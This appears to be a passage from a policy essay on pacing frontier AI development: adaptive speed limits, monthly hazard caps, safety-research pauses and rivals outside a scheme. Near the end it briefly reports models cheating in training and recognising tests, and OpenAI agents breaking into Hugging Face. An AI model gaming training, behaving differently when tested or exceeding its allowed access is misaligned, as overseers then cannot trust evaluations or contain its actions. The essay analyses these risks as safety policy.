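The second theorem in the 2026 paper assumes a finite set of technology levels and shows that, among rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent. That is, the regulator would never do better by replacing the rest of her rule partway through. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was not time-consistent, since the company came to believe that keeping it could make the world less safe. But the theorem is about a regulator who can enforce a limit, so it doesn't help a company that has made a promise on its own.

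In another version of the model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research, but this is less likely at larger scales. The same kind of limit is still the best rule. That fits the gate calculation above, where the pause is useful because somebody uses it to make repairs.

A cap in this model never falls, because the level it limits can't fall. After a bad result, the regulator can only hold the cap where it is. The parties to a compute scheme can make the next training run smaller, but the AI systems that already exist remain, so the model fits their situation better than it may seem.

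The theorems show what form a good limit takes, but not how high it should be. The regulator needs a prior estimate of the danger to calculate the limit, and there is no agreed estimate for AI. The model also assumes that harm accumulates each period while learning continues, so it excludes a failure that ends the process. It has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals beyond the regulator's reach.

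### Capping the risk each month

One way to set the height is to cap the hazard directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, lists four ways for the US government to slow its leading AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause. The government could also reserve most compute for customers and published safety research, or require companies to use older models for AI research.

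The group thinks the fourth option would be best if the government could carry it out well. Outside assessors would have the same access as employees and estimate the existential risk from each company over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates and might, for example, require each company to keep its risk below 1 percent a month. The assessors have to forecast risk because judging a company by its record doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible.

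An advantage of this cap is that it rewards any change that lowers the risk. A company could take a misaligned model out of use or choose a safer but less efficient training method, and then advance faster than it could under a fixed FLOP limit, which would stay the same after either change.

The 1 percent figure is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures in aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk of 1 percent a month, spread over roughly 730 hours, is about 14,000 times that limit. If three companies each ran this risk, the combined risk would reach 40 percent in 17 months. The group accepts the 1 percent figure only because it thinks even this much safety may be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is advancing so quickly.

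Assessors also have no way to measure a risk of 1 percent when there may be only one model at each scale. Their estimate would be a judgement, and companies would press them to lower it. If the true risk were three times their estimate, the total risk after 17 months would be 78 percent instead of 40.

A monthly cap has a further weakness when much of the danger is step hazard. Suppose a company plans to double its compute in one month, with a step hazard of 2 percent. If it spreads the doubling over four months, the hazard falls to 0.5 percent a month, which meets the cap, but the total is still 2 percent unless the company uses the extra months to make the model safer. The parties would therefore need a limit on total hazard as well as the monthly one.

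### Combining a ceiling with a deadline

A government that slows its own companies will also worry about a rival catching up. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline, meaning that no level of capability arrives more than a set number of months late. In the model, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

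hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The regulator has to write the rule before she knows how much knowledge a month of safety research produces.

Gan illustrates this with a scenario that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Getting from one point to the other takes 18 months at full speed. The deadline allows another 12 months, so the lab has at most 30.

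Operating the final model with no safety knowledge would carry a state hazard 57 times the ceiling, and bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. That fits within the 30 months as long as safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive than that, no rule can both meet the 30-month limit and keep the hazard under the ceiling, however the regulator schedules the pauses.

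One plan comes close to this limit. The lab spends a year using all of its compute for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest goes to safety. The plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. If the research is as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent under this plan, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At 69 percent of that productivity, the plan's risk is 8 percent.

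The ceiling alone guarantees far less than this. It limits the combined hazard from the three companies to 4.9 percent a month, and a hazard that stayed at that level for all 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan does better because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

The loss is large because customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts it at 13 percent of the five-year value of the lab's services. In the model, the lab's compute also doubles every six months throughout, and it is hard to see who would pay for those chips while the lab has no customers. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder plan with 7.5 months of safety work loses about 4 percent of the five-year value and leaves a risk of 8 percent.

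Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when extra time is most useful. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable models can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year's pause is the very start, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. A late pause can add risk, because the lab is waiting with a dangerous model already in use. If safety research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start the pause is the tenth month, but this lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

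The parties could tell which case they are in by checking at each gate how many safeguards from the previous scale are still effective. If most are, the parties should do more of the safety work early. If most have to be replaced, a long pause at the start would be partly wasted.

### When the inputs are guesses

All these results depend on invented or assumed numbers. The 2 percent per doubling in the gate calculation is invented. Gan's 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and called it highly uncertain. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the same example, in which careful regulation reduces the risk to 40 percent, by assuming that a 12-month pause would produce that reduction. The drop from 75 to 8 percent is therefore a calculation from two guesses and a set of chosen formulas, not a forecast.

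Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with much lower medians, of 5 to 10 percent, though for somewhat different questions. If the full-speed risk were 5 percent and every hazard in the scenario shrank in proportion, the highest monthly hazard would be about 4.4 percent. That is below the ceiling of 4.9 percent, so the same rule would require no slowdown.

Some conclusions depend less on the starting guess. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tests a policy that moves compute from customers to safety research early on and leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. The policy cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. In both cases H falls by about half. People who disagree about the size of the danger can therefore agree on which policy reduces it more, even if they disagree about whether the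 reduction is worth taking compute from customers.

They would still need to know how much safety research reduces the danger, which no one has measured. The gate calculation depends on the same unknown. A gate may justify its delay if the work done there cuts later hazard by a tenth, but it only adds delay if that work has no effect.

### Rivals and the cost of waiting

Waiting can increase the risk even when the lab has no rival. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, limiting the share of compute used for capability research raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every dangerous level. Requiring the lab to use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points.

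A year's pause at the start is an odd exception because it lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. The lab resumes with more compute and so passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that a rapid advance is no more dangerous per step than a slow one, but many people fear that unused compute would lead to a dangerous jump once a pause ends. Limiting the size of each step after the pause would prevent some of that jump, but would also give up the time saved by advancing faster.

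A rival outside the scheme limits how long the parties can wait. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies halted. A year allows two six-month gates or six two-month gates.

If the benefit of a gate depends on how long people work there, splitting the same total time into a few long gates or many short ones makes little difference to the risk. Suppose again that six months of work cuts later hazard by a tenth, and that two months cuts it by about 3.5 percent, which compounds to a tenth over six months. Over a 100-fold rise, two six-month gates give a risk of 11.3 percent and six two-month gates give 11.4 percent. Spending the whole year on safety before the first step gives 10.2 percent. The doublings in the earlier calculation did better than fourfold steps mainly because they allowed three years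 of work between steps in total, instead of a year and a half.

The parties can get more time by bringing the rival into the scheme. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and steal. But if a rival can't be slowed or persuaded, a long series of gates may only change which country takes the dangerous step.

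### What scaling has already taught

In March 2023, a number of well-known people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote this June that the letter looks premature in hindsight. They argued that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers.

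This is a serious objection to any scheme of gates. If developers had stopped at GPT-4, evaluators would have had no stronger models to test, and much of what is now known about how models cheat in training or recognise tests would have been discovered later. For this reason, the 2026 paper treats learning by doing as a benefit, and its speed limit rises when the regulator learns something reassuring.

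But the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about how likely one is. At a hazard of 2 percent per doubling, ten doublings would pass without a catastrophe 82 percent of the time. To rule out that hazard at the usual 95 percent level, developers would need about 150 doublings without a catastrophe, which would multiply compute by roughly 10⁴⁵. A developer who cites three years without a catastrophe as evidence of safety is showing the weak optimism that the 2024 paper warns about.

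The more useful lessons have come from recoverable failures. A month after Koh and Sanguanmoo's remark, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and within weeks OpenAI and Anthropic had added monitors and stronger isolation. A pause in 2023 might have delayed both the incident and the repairs. It is harder to say whether those repairs would also prevent an irreversible failure, because they address behaviour already seen in models at the present scale.
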